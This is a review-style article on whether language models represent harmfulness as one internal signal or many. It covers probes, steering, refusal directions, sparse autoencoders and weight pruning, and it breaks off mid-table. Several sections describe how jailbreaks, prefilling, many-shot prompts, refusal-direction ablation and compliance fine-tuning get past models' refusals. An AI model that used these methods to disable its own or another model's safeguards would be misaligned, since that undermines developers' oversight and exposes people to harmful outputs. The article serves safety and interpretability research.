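# Is Harmfulness One Internal Representation in Language Models or Many?

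## How researchers look for harmfulness inside a language model

Developers train chat models such as Llama or Gemma to answer ordinary requests and decline dangerous ones. A model that does this has to distinguish the two somewhere in its internal calculations. Researchers who record those calculations and look for the distinction usually find one. They disagree about whether it is a single signal for harm in general or a different signal for each kind of harm.

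*The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (Park, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) pairs harmful requests with harmless ones. One pair contrasts a request for help coding a virus that deletes files with a request for a tool that backs files up. Another contrasts a request for a post mocking an ethnic group as subhuman with a request for a post celebrating the group's contributions. Most people would call both the virus and the mocking post harmful, but for reasons with little in common, since the virus destroys property and the post degrades people. If the model represents both kinds of harm in the same way, a monitor built from malware examples should have a good chance of catching the racist post too.

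### Where the measurement happens

A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back. This running vector is the residual stream. For the token at position $t$ and layer $l$, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write the update as

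$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \text{MLP}^{l}(x_t)$$

The attention term brings in information from the token itself and the tokens before it, and the MLP term (a small neural network inside the layer) processes that information. Because layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth equals the token's starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel between layers, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. It also points out that no single coordinate has a special status, because rotating the whole space, and the model's matrices with it, would not change what the model does. Researchers therefore look for directions in the space and pay less attention to individual coordinates.

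Researchers must therefore choose a layer and a token position for every measurement. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last token of the user's request is the first place where the vector can reflect the whole request. Zhao and colleagues measure harmfulness at that token. They measure refusal, which they find to be a separate signal, a few tokens later, at the end of the formatting markers that follow the request. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the direction for self-harm rotates substantially between early and late layers. Two papers that report a harm direction for the same model may have measured different things if they used different layers or token positions.

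### Directions and the angles between them

The standard way to find a direction is the difference in means. Researchers run a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the vectors in each set, and subtract:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{p \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(p)$$

Prompts from one kind of harm give a category direction. Prompts pooled over all kinds give a general harm direction.

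The subtraction cancels whatever the two sets share, so what remains depends on the choice of harmless prompts. If the harmful set were about hacking and the harmless set about cooking, much of $v$ would reflect the difference in topic. Park and colleagues guard against this by matching each pair in topic and sentence form, with 100 pairs per category. *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to make each harmful question harmless with as few changes as possible. Zhao and colleagues took their harmless prompts from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and XSTest, a set of innocent questions containing alarming words, so topic cancels less cleanly in their directions. Despite the careful matching, Park and colleagues' two sets still differ in refusal as well as harm, because they kept only the pairs where the model refused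 the harmful request and answered the harmless one.

Suppose a model's residual stream holds two numbers instead of thousands. Two harmful malware requests produce $(6, 3)$ and $(4, 5)$, with mean $(5, 4)$. Two harmless programming requests produce $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 2)$, with mean $(1, 1)$. The malware direction is $(5, 4) - (1, 1) = (4, 3)$. If hateful posts average $(2, 7)$ and harmless posts average $(2, 2)$, the hate direction is $(2, 7) - (2, 2) = (0, 5)$.

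Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, whatever their lengths:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|} = \frac{4 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 5}{5 \cdot 5} = 0.6$$

A cosine of 1 means two directions are the same, and 0 means they are perpendicular; 0.6 is an angle of about 53 degrees. That is not especially close in two dimensions, but in 4,096 dimensions two random directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so 0.6 is a very large overlap by comparison. But squaring the cosine gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other, which here is only 36%. The same figure can therefore be used to argue for one harm signal or for many.

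### Reading the signal and changing it

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations. The simplest kind multiplies the vector by a list of weights, $w \cdot h$, and calls the text harmful if the score passes a threshold. The difference in means can do this job itself, but it ignores how widely examples scatter within each class, and a probe that corrects for the scatter can do much better. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the two using the family of directions

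$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1} \Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means, $\Sigma_W$ records the scatter within classes, $I$ is the identity matrix, and a larger $\lambda$ pulls the result back toward the plain difference. They scored each direction by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example outscores a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). The best probes reached 0.96 to 0.98, and the difference in means only 0.60 to 0.89. Their concepts were truthfulness and sentiment, but something similar happens with harm: the self-harm study found that in Google's Gemma-3-4B a trained probe picks up a signal that the single contrastive direction separates only weakly, because the signal spreads over many dimensions. A weak result along one direction is poor evidence that a model lacks the concept.

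Probes show that information is present. They leave open whether the model uses it. To test that, researchers steer, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model runs and watching its behavior:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength. When Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions at layer nine of Llama 3 8B, the model refused 94% of them. Adding any direction strongly enough will disturb a model, though, so good steering experiments control for strength. Sadeghi and Becker compare directions only at settings that disturb the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount. Park and colleagues compare one of their effects with that of random directions. They also needed a strength of 0.6 to steer Qwen (Alibaba's model), while 0.25 was enough for Llama and Gemma, and they warn against comparing effect sizes between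 the models.

Ablation tests whether a behavior depends on a particular component, such as the part of the activations that lies along one direction. Researchers remove the component and check whether the behavior goes away. Steering, by contrast, can show that a signal is enough to produce a behavior.

All of these methods start from labels that a person or another model supplies. A sparse autoencoder starts without them. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation $x$ as a combination of many "features", only a few of them active at once. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) gives the encoding step as

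$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero and the list $f(x)$ is far longer than $x$. A second matrix rebuilds $x$ from the active features, and each of its columns is a direction that researchers can inspect and name. The appeal for the present question is obvious: one could simply look at whether the features for malware and for hate are the same. In practice the inventory can come out mixed. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) describes one safety feature that covers virtually every harm category and another that targets systemic fraud and institutional harm.

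Sparse autoencoders have also been disappointing as detectors. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used them to try to detect harmful intent in prompts of a different kind from the training data, and found that linear probes did better. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, likewise matched several of the method's apparent successes with simple baselines. The features a sparse autoencoder finds are a good source of hypotheses about how a model divides up harm, but those hypotheses need checking against the other tools.

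### Three meanings of "one representation"

People who say that a model has one representation of harm can mean at least three things. In the geometric sense, the directions for different categories of harm nearly coincide, with cosine similarities close to 1. In the causal sense, one intervention changes the model's behavior for every category. In the predictive sense, a detector trained on one category works on the others.

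The two-number model shows that a detector for one kind of harm can work on another even when their directions differ. Scaling the malware direction to length 1 gives $(0.8, 0.6)$, which can be used as a detector. Harmful malware requests score 6.4 on average and harmless ones 1.4, so a sensible threshold is the midpoint, 3.9. Hateful posts score 5.8 and harmless posts 2.8, so the malware detector also sorts posts correctly, although the malware and hateful-post directions are 53 degrees apart.

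Suppose the later layers treat a coding request as harmful when the first number exceeds 3, and a post as harmful when the second number exceeds 3. Subtracting the malware direction from a typical malware request moves it from $(5, 4)$ to $(1, 1)$, and the model no longer treats it as harmful. The same subtraction moves a typical hateful post from $(2, 7)$ to $(-2, 4)$, but the second number is still above 3, so the model still treats the post as harmful. This model has one representation of harm in the predictive sense and two in the causal sense.

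A detector can also fail on a new kind of harm when the two harm directions are identical. Suppose harmless requests about money average $(6, 5)$ and fraudulent ones $(10, 8)$. The fraud direction is then $(4, 3)$, the same as the malware direction, so their cosine is exactly 1. Yet the harmless money requests average 7.8 on the malware detector, far above its threshold, so the detector flags everything. An AUROC computed on the money requests alone would still look excellent, because fraudulent requests score higher than harmless ones. But a deployed monitor needs a threshold, and the malware threshold does not carry over to money requests.

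In real models too, a direction that detects a concept well can be poor at controlling behavior, at least for concepts other than harm. For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe direction steered only 21% to 64% as strongly as the difference in means, with side effects held equal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports a direction that separates real from invented content perfectly (an AUROC of 1.000), while the direction that changes the model's behavior has an AUROC of only about 0.7. The cosine similarity between the two directions was 0.12 to 0.20 in four models.

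Part of the explanation may be that probes use any pattern that predicts the label, including patterns that later layers barely use. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most downstream influence. Median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%, and steering improved substantially. Researchers who claim that a model represents harm as one thing should therefore say which test they used.

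### How harm gets divided into kinds

Researchers also have to decide what counts as a kind of harm. Several studies that compare harm directions use CatQA, a set of questions that Bhardwaj, Do and Poria built to test model safety (*Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, 2024). It has 550 questions in 11 categories, each with five subcategories of ten questions.

| Category | Subcategories |
|---|---|
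| Illegal activity | theft and robbery; drugs; weapons; trafficking in people; cybercrime |
| Child abuse | neglect; physical abuse; psychological abuse; sexual exploitation; predators online |
| Hate, harassment and violence | terrorism and extremism; hatred of racial or ethnic groups; hostility to religions; violence based on gender; bullying online |
| Malware and viruses | ransomware; spyware; adware; trojans; malicious software in general |
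| Physical harm | assault; self-harm; making weapons; handling dangerous materials; unsafe practices |
| Economic harm | market manipulation; financial fraud; fake job offers; fake investments; theft of intellectual property |
| Fraud and deception | phishing; scams; counterfeits; stolen identities; misleading advertising |
| Adult content | erotic writing; pornography; nude images; explicit dialogue; adult humor |
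| Political campaigning | lobbying; activism; election ads; partisan commentary; misinformation about politics |
| Privacy violation | doxxing (publishing someone's personal details); deepfakes; surveillance; stolen data; location tracking |
| Tailored financial advice | taxes; debt; retirement planning; property; personal investments |

Bhardwaj and colleagues took these categories from the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta. Retirement planning and lobbying are on the list because a company did not want its model to do them, which does not make them harmful. The questions in these categories often do involve harm, such as exploiting a loophole or misleading voters, but some are mild. One is about how to use tax loopholes to pay less on retirement income. If the direction for financial advice points away from the direction for child abuse, the difference may therefore reflect company policy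 more than how models represent harm.

The categories also have unclear boundaries. Cybercrime falls under illegal activity while ransomware has its own category, and weapons appear in two categories. Self-harm is grouped with assault. There is no category for biological weapons, a central concern in AI safety.

Other datasets divide harm into different categories. BeaverTails, which *SafeSteer* (2025) uses alongside CatQA, has 14, and SORRY-Bench, one of the sources for Zhao and colleagues, has 44. There is no reason to expect the number of harm signals in a model to match any of these counts.

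Researchers hold four views on whether language models represent harmfulness as one signal or many. The first is that a single direction marks harmful text of every kind. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), for example, learns one harm direction per layer and reports a pattern that is stable across diverse categories. Zhao and colleagues represent the second view, that harm directions differ from one category to another. Park and colleagues hold the third, that the categories share a common core and each adds something of its own. Proponents of the fourth doubt the other three, because they think the directions may track topic, wording or how likely the model is to refuse, and that nobody has yet isolated harmfulness itself.

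## The case for one signal: directions that work across harm categories

The idea that one direction could cover every kind of harm grew out of research on refusal. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful instructions from several public collections and on harmless instructions from Alpaca. They did this at each layer for each formatting marker between the user's request and the model's reply, and kept the resulting direction that best controlled refusal.

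Adding that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When the researchers removed it throughout the model, refusals of harmful requests largely disappeared. Their test requests came from JailbreakBench, which has ten categories of misuse, including malware, harassment, fraud and physical harm. People understandably took this as evidence for a single harm signal, because if malware and harassment had separate signals, one might expect each to need its own intervention.

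Arditi and colleagues called the vector a refusal direction because of what it does. They allowed that it might represent "harm" or "danger" instead, and cited earlier work that treated harmfulness as distinct from refusal. Even the claim about refusal is now more complicated, because Wollschläger and colleagues later found cones of directions that control it, as *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, recounts.

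### One harm direction per layer

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* makes a more direct claim about harm. It derives its directions from WildGuardMix, a mixed collection of prompts labeled harmful or safe. The labels describe the prompt, not the model's reply. At each layer, the study fits a direction with a probe that corrects for scatter, then scores each prompt by the cosine similarity between its last-token vector and that direction.

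In Llama 3.1 8B, harmful prompts score near zero up to about layer 8, climb steadily through the middle layers, and end at roughly 0.4 or more. Harmless prompts stay near zero or fluctuate. The study reports the same pattern in Mistral, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3. Its explanation is that early layers mostly encode surface features of the text, while harmful intent depends on the combined meaning of the words, which the model computes in later layers.

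The increase shows that harmful and harmless prompts become easier to separate with depth. But each layer has its own direction, so it does not show one fixed vector growing stronger, and it would also happen if several harm signals developed in parallel.

The study describes the pattern as stable across harm categories, but its main stability test doesn't compare categories. The researchers split the pooled data at random five times, using 80% for training each time, and the resulting directions had cosine similarities above 0.97. Every split contained roughly the same mixture of harms, and any two random 80% samples share about four fifths of their examples, so one would expect high similarities even if malware and hate had quite different directions.

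The study's breakdown by kind of prompt tests the category claim better. The onset is the average layer at which the score first passes a set threshold, and the rising share is the fraction of layer-to-layer steps in which the score rises.

| Kind of prompt | Onset, Llama 3.1 8B | Onset, OLMo 2 7B | Rising share, Llama 3.1 8B | Rising share, OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 7.4 | 5.9 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
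| Violence and physical harm | 9.1 | 8.7 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hate speech | 10.8 | 9.4 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cyberattack | 11.3 | 10.2 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Sexual content | 12.7 | 11.9 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Direct harmful request | 14.2 | 13.1 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Social stereotypes | 19.4 | 21.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Harmless | none | none | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Violence, hate, cyberattacks and sexual content look alike, and the rows have the same order of onset in both models. This supports the single-signal view in the predictive sense. Social stereotypes are the exception, because their scores rise only slightly more consistently than those of harmless prompts, and the study concludes that one direction is not enough for diffuse harms of this kind. However, an algorithm chose the pooled direction to separate a mixture of harms from harmless text, so that direction should detect most of those harms whether or not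 they share a representation.

Other results in the study suggest that the learned direction matters less than the headline result implies. A detector that used the trajectories scored 86.3 out of 100 on Llama (measured by F1, which penalizes both missed harms and false alarms), but it still scored 77.2 when random directions replaced the learned ones. Performance also depended on the training data. Directions learned from WildGuardMix scored 97.6 on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, while those learned from Aegis scored 84.9.

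The study also tested whether the harm direction affects behavior by removing it. On 200 jailbreak prompts that the models normally refuse, removing the direction at the layer where the score climbs fastest cut Llama's refusal rate from 94.5% to 61.0% and OLMo's from 93.0% to 58.5%. Removing it at an early or late layer lowered the rate by only 2.5 to 6.5 points. The direction therefore matters to behavior, although the comparison was with other layers, not with random directions at the same layer. The behavior measured was refusal, and the study reads its signal at the last token before the model replies, where a decision to refuse should also be visible.

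### Separating harmfulness from refusal

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. A direction that separates the two kinds of request could therefore track harmfulness, the upcoming refusal, or both. Zhao and colleagues tried to distinguish harmfulness from refusal in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Chat templates add markers after the user's last word to close the user's turn and, in some templates, open the assistant's. When the researchers left these markers out, Llama 3 refused 58.9% of a set of harmful requests, down from 96.0%. Llama 2 fell from 100% to 85.3% and Qwen2 from 98.0% to 81.3%. The requests were the same, so some of the refusal seems to form while the model processes the markers. This suggested reading the model's internal state at two places, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the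 template.

Next they needed prompts on which harm and refusal disagree. Some harmful requests slip through and get an answer. Some harmless ones get a refusal because they sound bad: Llama 3 declined to explain how to "strangle options" to make money, though a strangle is an ordinary options trade. For each of these misjudged prompts, the researchers asked whether its activation $h$ lay closer to the average of harmful requests that the model refused or to the average of harmless requests that it answered:

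$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{answered harmless}})$$

At the end of the instruction, the scores of misjudged prompts mostly matched whether the prompts were actually harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to answer had positive scores, and harmless requests that it went on to refuse had negative ones. At the end of the template, the pattern reversed, and prompts grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse. In Llama 2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

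The difference in means gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the average cosine similarity between these directions is about 0.1. For comparison, the average cosine similarity with the refusal direction is 0.57 for instructions the model refuses and −0.14 for instructions it answers. The low similarity between the two directions is weak evidence on its own that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, because directions taken from different tokens can differ for reasons unrelated to harm.

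Steering alone doesn't show whether the harmfulness and refusal directions are distinct either, because both cause refusals. The harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse up to 94% of harmless requests, and the refusal direction made it refuse all of them. On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. The harmfulness direction may make a request look harmful, which then leads to refusal, while the refusal direction triggers refusal directly. Or both may be refusal directions of different strength.

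The reply-inversion test distinguishes these two explanations. The researchers followed each request by asking the model whether it could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" if it could not. Adding a direction that represents harmfulness should therefore push the model toward "Certainly", while adding one that represents refusal should push it toward "No". When the researchers added the harmfulness direction to harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, Qwen2 began to answer "Certainly". When they added the refusal direction, it generally kept answering "No". Subtracting the harmfulness direction from harmful requests led the model to call them harmless, while subtracting the refusal direction did not.

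This is clever, and it is the best evidence in the paper, but it has a flaw that the researchers disclose in an appendix. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token, including the final markers, because it had almost no effect when confined to the earlier tokens. Some of the contrast between the two conditions may therefore come from where they added each direction.

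A second experiment partly addresses this problem. The researchers extracted directions at a range of token positions and added each one in the same place, before the question. The direction from the end of the instruction changed the answers most in both Qwen2 and Llama 3.

The word "refusal" may also be inaccurate here, since a model that answers "No" to a question about harm has not declined to answer it. The refusal direction may promote negative openings to a reply more than a decision to decline. If so, it should have a different name, but it would be even less plausible as a representation of harm.

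Attacks provide further evidence that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal score while the harmfulness score stayed high. Fine-tuning a model on up to 400 examples of compliance made it accept harmful requests but barely changed its harmfulness score for those requests. If both scores measured the same signal, they should have changed together. However, persuasive jailbreaks, which add reasons to help to a request, sometimes lowered the harmfulness score too.

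All this undercuts the argument from a shared refusal direction to a shared concept of harm. A language model could detect different kinds of harm through separate signals that all feed one refusal mechanism. Disabling that mechanism would then suppress refusals across harm categories, as Arditi and colleagues found. Consistent with this, Zhao and colleagues report that refusal directions are much more alike across categories than harmfulness directions are.

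### Harm directions that do not depend on refusal

Directions that work in models that don't refuse are better evidence for the single-signal view. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested three small models from each of four families: a base model without chat training, a chat model, and a version of the chat model from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. A direction derived from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples separated the two kinds of prompt with an average AUROC of 0.982. The AUROC in the models without a refusal direction was within 0.003 of that in the ordinary chat models.

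The harmful examples all came from AdvBench, but the direction also worked on two other datasets, with an AUROC of 0.961 on HarmBench and 0.962 on JailbreakBench. It also distinguished harmful requests from XSTest's innocent but alarming questions (0.975 or better), so it did not simply detect alarming words. In the raw data, a classifier that used only the final punctuation mark scored above 0.99, so Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before making the comparison.

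In three of the families, directions from the base model worked nearly as well in the chat model as the chat model's own directions. Gemma 3 was the exception because chat training had rotated its direction by 73 degrees. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) also found that probes from base models kept their accuracy in later versions of those models. Much of the signal therefore seems to exist before refusal training.

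Llorente-Saguer also argues that the signal is concentrated along one direction. After removing the difference in means from the activations and fitting a new direction to what was left, the average AUROC in the four chat models fell to 0.598, and in the two Qwen models almost to chance. This looks like excellent evidence for a single signal, but much of the drop follows from the arithmetic. If $v$ is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, then for any direction $w$ perpendicular to $v$,

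$$w \cdot \mu_{\text{harmful}} - w \cdot \mu_{\text{harmless}} = w \cdot v = 0$$

So the two averages are the same along every remaining direction on the data used for fitting, which leaves little information that a linear detector can use to separate the two groups.

A model with two harm signals would show the same drop. In the two-number model from the previous section, the malware direction was $(4, 3)$ and the hate direction was $(0, 5)$. With equal numbers of each, the pooled direction is $(2, 4)$. After this direction is removed, malicious coding requests and hateful posts each still sit 2.2 units from their harmless counterparts, but in opposite directions, so the gaps cancel in the pooled average. A pooled detector would find almost nothing, even though each kind of harm could still be detected separately.

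The choice of tokens also matters. Llorente-Saguer's main harm direction uses each coordinate's highest value anywhere in the prompt. Using the last token of the formatted prompt instead, as Arditi and colleagues did, gives a direction about 73 degrees away, and removing that direction hardly affects detection with the first method. These measurements can't distinguish between two views of one signal and two separate signals.

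*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports that, on an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sounded harmful. Thresholds set on one dataset did not work on another, as with the money requests in the previous section.

Zhao and colleagues ran a tougher test of their harmfulness score on an OpenAI moderation dataset that covers eight kinds of harm, such as self-harm, harassment and graphic violence. The score from Llama 2 flagged between 80% and 94% of each kind, which is about what a universal harm signal should achieve. The scores from Qwen2 and Llama 3 flagged only 20% to 53%. Many of these texts are comments, not requests, so the format may explain the low rates as much as the kind of harm does. Llama 2's high rates are also less impressive because its score flagged about 65% of the safe prompts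 in another dataset, ToxicChat.

The directions that transfer successfully all come from datasets that mix several kinds of harm. AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench each contain requests about hacking, violence, fraud and more, so a direction derived from one of them is already based on most of the kinds of harm in the others. These results show that one direction can detect many kinds of harm fairly well. Showing that a model represents those harms in the same way would require deriving directions from one kind of harm at a time.

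## The case for one mechanism: shared weights behind harmful answers

Researchers can test whether two kinds of harm share anything inside a model by starting from one kind and seeing what happens to the other. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (Orgad, Wei and colleagues, 2026) does this with the model's weights instead of its directions. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, which stay fixed afterwards and determine how each layer transforms the residual stream.

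Zhao and colleagues asked how a model recognizes a harmful request, while Orgad and colleagues asked what a model needs to write a harmful answer once an attack has got past its refusals. A model could write every kind of harmful answer with the same weights and still recognize harm through several signals, or it could recognize harm through one signal and write different kinds of harmful answers with different weights.

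### Finding the weights

The method starts from harmful answers, which chat models rarely give. The researchers disabled refusal in a copy of each model and collected its answers to requests from AdvBench, 412 for finding weights and 100 for choosing settings. For each request and answer $x$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{request})$$

so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to give that answer. Each weight then gets a score, averaged over the examples:

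$$I(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}\left[W_{ij}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W_{ij}}\right]$$

The second factor, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by $-W_{ij}$, so the loss changes by roughly $-I(W_{ij})$. A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of −0.2 scores −0.1. Removing it would raise the loss by about 0.1 and make the harmful answer less likely, which means the weight was helping to produce that answer. A weight of −0.3 with the same gradient scores +0.06, so removing it would make the harmful answer more likely. Only weights with strongly negative scores are candidates for removal.

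Many of these candidates also help with ordinary writing. The researchers therefore ran the same calculation on harmless Alpaca instructions, this time ignoring the sign, because a weight that strongly affects ordinary tasks in either direction is worth keeping. They removed only the difference between the two sets:

$$S(p,q) = S^{\text{harmful}}(q) - S^{\text{benign}}(p)$$

Here $q$ is the fraction of weights that count as important for harmful answers and $p$ the fraction that count as important for harmless ones. The remaining weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of the model's parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters.

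For Llama 3.1 8B, $q$ was 0.004%, at least four times the share of weights that the researchers removed. Most of Llama's top weights for harmful answers must therefore have ranked high for ordinary tasks too. The method finds the small set of weights that harmful answers do not share with harmless ones. Orgad and colleagues also note that these weights are necessary for harmful answers but far from sufficient, since a model that keeps only those weights collapses.

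### How much the removal achieves

The researchers tested the pruned models on HEx-PHI, a separate set of harmful requests, using five of its categories: malware, physical harm, privacy violation, adult content and hate speech. An automatic grader, StrongREJECT, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. Pruned models might score lower just because they refuse more, so the most demanding test disabled refusal and started each answer with a compliant opening (prefilling).

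Pruning still reduced harm in this test, but less on new data than on familiar data. On the AdvBench validation requests, it cut the harm score by 82% in Llama 3.1 8B, 95% in Qwen2.5 14B and 91% in Qwen2.5 32B. It lowered scores on TriviaQA, a trivia quiz, by no more than five percentage points. On HEx-PHI, Llama's harm score fell only from 0.67 to 0.35, and the pruned Qwen models scored 0.13 and 0.46. Two of the three models could therefore still produce a fair amount of harmful content under the strongest attack.

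Other attacks gave similarly mixed results. Pruning nearly eliminated harmful answers to a role-play attack in ten languages. It also lowered Llama's score from 0.425 to 0.239 on a prompt with 256 fabricated examples of compliance, but with 16 examples, the pruned Llama did no better than the original.

The controls are good. Removing the same number of randomly chosen weights of similar size had essentially no effect, and removing the next-ranked weights reduced harm by less. The researchers also tried the method on factual knowledge, but it failed to isolate that ability. As trivia accuracy fell, the ability to give harmful answers fell roughly in proportion. The method therefore doesn't isolate every ability it is applied to.

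### From one kind of harm to another

The cross-category test required examples of one harm that did not also involve the other. A request for malware that steals personal data, for instance, fits both malware and privacy violation. The researchers had a language model label every AdvBench request with all the categories it fit, kept the requests that fit the first category but not the second, and checked the result by hand. They then also removed overlapping requests from the test category. They ran a comparison only if at least 50 examples remained, because smaller sets tended to damage the model.

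For almost all pairs of categories, removing the weights found from one category's harmful answers also reduced harmful answers in the other. Removing weights found from malware answers, for example, substantially reduced hate speech, instructions for physical harm and adult content. The categories therefore share a mechanism in the causal sense. In the two-number model, by contrast, subtracting the malware direction left the hateful post as hateful as before.

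The shared weights that Orgad and colleagues found are also better evidence for a single mechanism than the shared refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, because separate harm signals could all feed into one refusal direction. Orgad and colleagues measured harm with refusal already disabled, so that explanation is unlikely to account for their result.

The weight sets also overlap. The researchers measured this with the Jaccard index, the number of weights in both sets divided by the number in at least one. In all three models, overlap was consistently higher between pairs of harm categories than between a harm category and trivia, where it was close to zero. The low overlap with trivia is weaker evidence than it seems, because the method had already excluded weights that matter for ordinary tasks. The overlap between harm categories is more informative, since nothing in the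 procedure favors selecting the same weights for malware and physical harm.

However, the harmful answers all came from models complying with requests their developers had trained them to refuse. The shared weights could therefore support answers on forbidden topics, whatever the reason those topics are forbidden. A test with financial advice suggests this. The researchers asked the pruned models harmless financial questions, a subject close to requests that models learn to decline, such as insider trading. Llama's refusal rate rose from 2.3% to 70.1%. The Qwen models still answered, but the 14B version apologized first 73% of the time and the 32B version 46% of the time, which neither had done before pruning. Orgad and colleagues expected such spillover because they think the mechanism depends closely on what a model has learned to refuse. If so, company policy may shape the mechanism's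 boundaries as much as harm does.

The weights that different harms share are few but spread across many layers, rather than concentrated in a single step that every harmful answer passes through, as the word "mechanism" might suggest. The researchers tested this by restricting the pruning to blocks of consecutive layers. In each model, a block of five to seven layers was enough to reproduce the removal of refusal. Reproducing the effect on harmful answers took half the layers in Llama, and in the Qwen models no block covering half the layers was enough.

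### Writing harm and recognizing it

Orgad and colleagues also asked whether the same weights let a model understand harm. They compared four abilities: giving harmful answers, refusing harmful requests, explaining why a request is harmful, and saying yes or no when asked whether it is. Removing the weights for harmful answers had these effects:

| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B, before | After | Qwen2.5 14B, before | After |
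|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers (score, 0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The models could still recognize and explain harm. The researchers call these abilities largely intact, which is generous for Llama, because it now called a third of the harmless requests harmful. All these figures come from answers with a prefilled opening. Without one, both pruned models refused nearly all requests to give a harmful answer or to explain why a request was harmful. Pruning raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen declined to explain from 1% to 99%. When asked only whether a request was harmful, pruned Qwen declined to answer 91% of the time, but pruned Llama only 18%.

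The separation also holds at least partly in the other direction. Removing refusal left both models able to write harmful answers, as expected. In Qwen, removing the weights for recognizing harm made the model answer "no" to every harmful request but did not increase harmful answers. The weight sets for any two of the abilities had a Jaccard overlap below 0.033. In Llama, however, the researchers found no way to remove the ability to recognize harm without also damaging the model's trivia answers and coherence, so recognition in that model seems to depend on general language processing.

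An older method of removing refusal deletes about 2,600 times as many weights as the researchers' own. After it was applied, Qwen could still write fluently about harmful subjects but could no longer explain what was wrong with them. For example, it explained that a request to pirate software was harmful because the phrase "pirate software" is ambiguous.

Given these results, the shared weights are only limited evidence about harmfulness directions. Zhao and colleagues and Llorente-Saguer measured directions related to recognizing harm, and recognition mostly uses other weights. A model could use the same weights to produce malware and hateful text but recognize them through different signals in the request, or even in its own answer.

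Pruning does not erase the model's knowledge, either. Fine-tuning the pruned models on 30 harmful examples restored much, but not all, of their ability to give harmful answers. When another language model rated how useful the answers would be to a malicious person, the unpruned models had a median of 9 out of 10, and the pruned ones scored lower. Some answers had the right form but lacked the requested content. When asked for a tool that writes fake reviews, the pruned Llama gave only a name and a one-sentence description. It also wrote a poem condemning genocide when asked for one praising it.

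### When the separation appears

Llorente-Saguer found that base models already separate harmful from harmless requests. The weights behind harmful answers develop on a different schedule. Orgad and colleagues compared models at different stages of training, including a series of checkpoints from OLMo 3 7B. For each one, they looked for the largest reduction in harm that lowered the TriviaQA score by at most five percentage points. The last column shows the same test with refusal disabled, which they ran only on instruction-trained models.

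| Model or checkpoint | Reduction in harm, prefilling only | With refusal also disabled |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base | 37% | |
| OLMo 3, mid-training | 46% | |
| OLMo 3, long-context training | 70% | |
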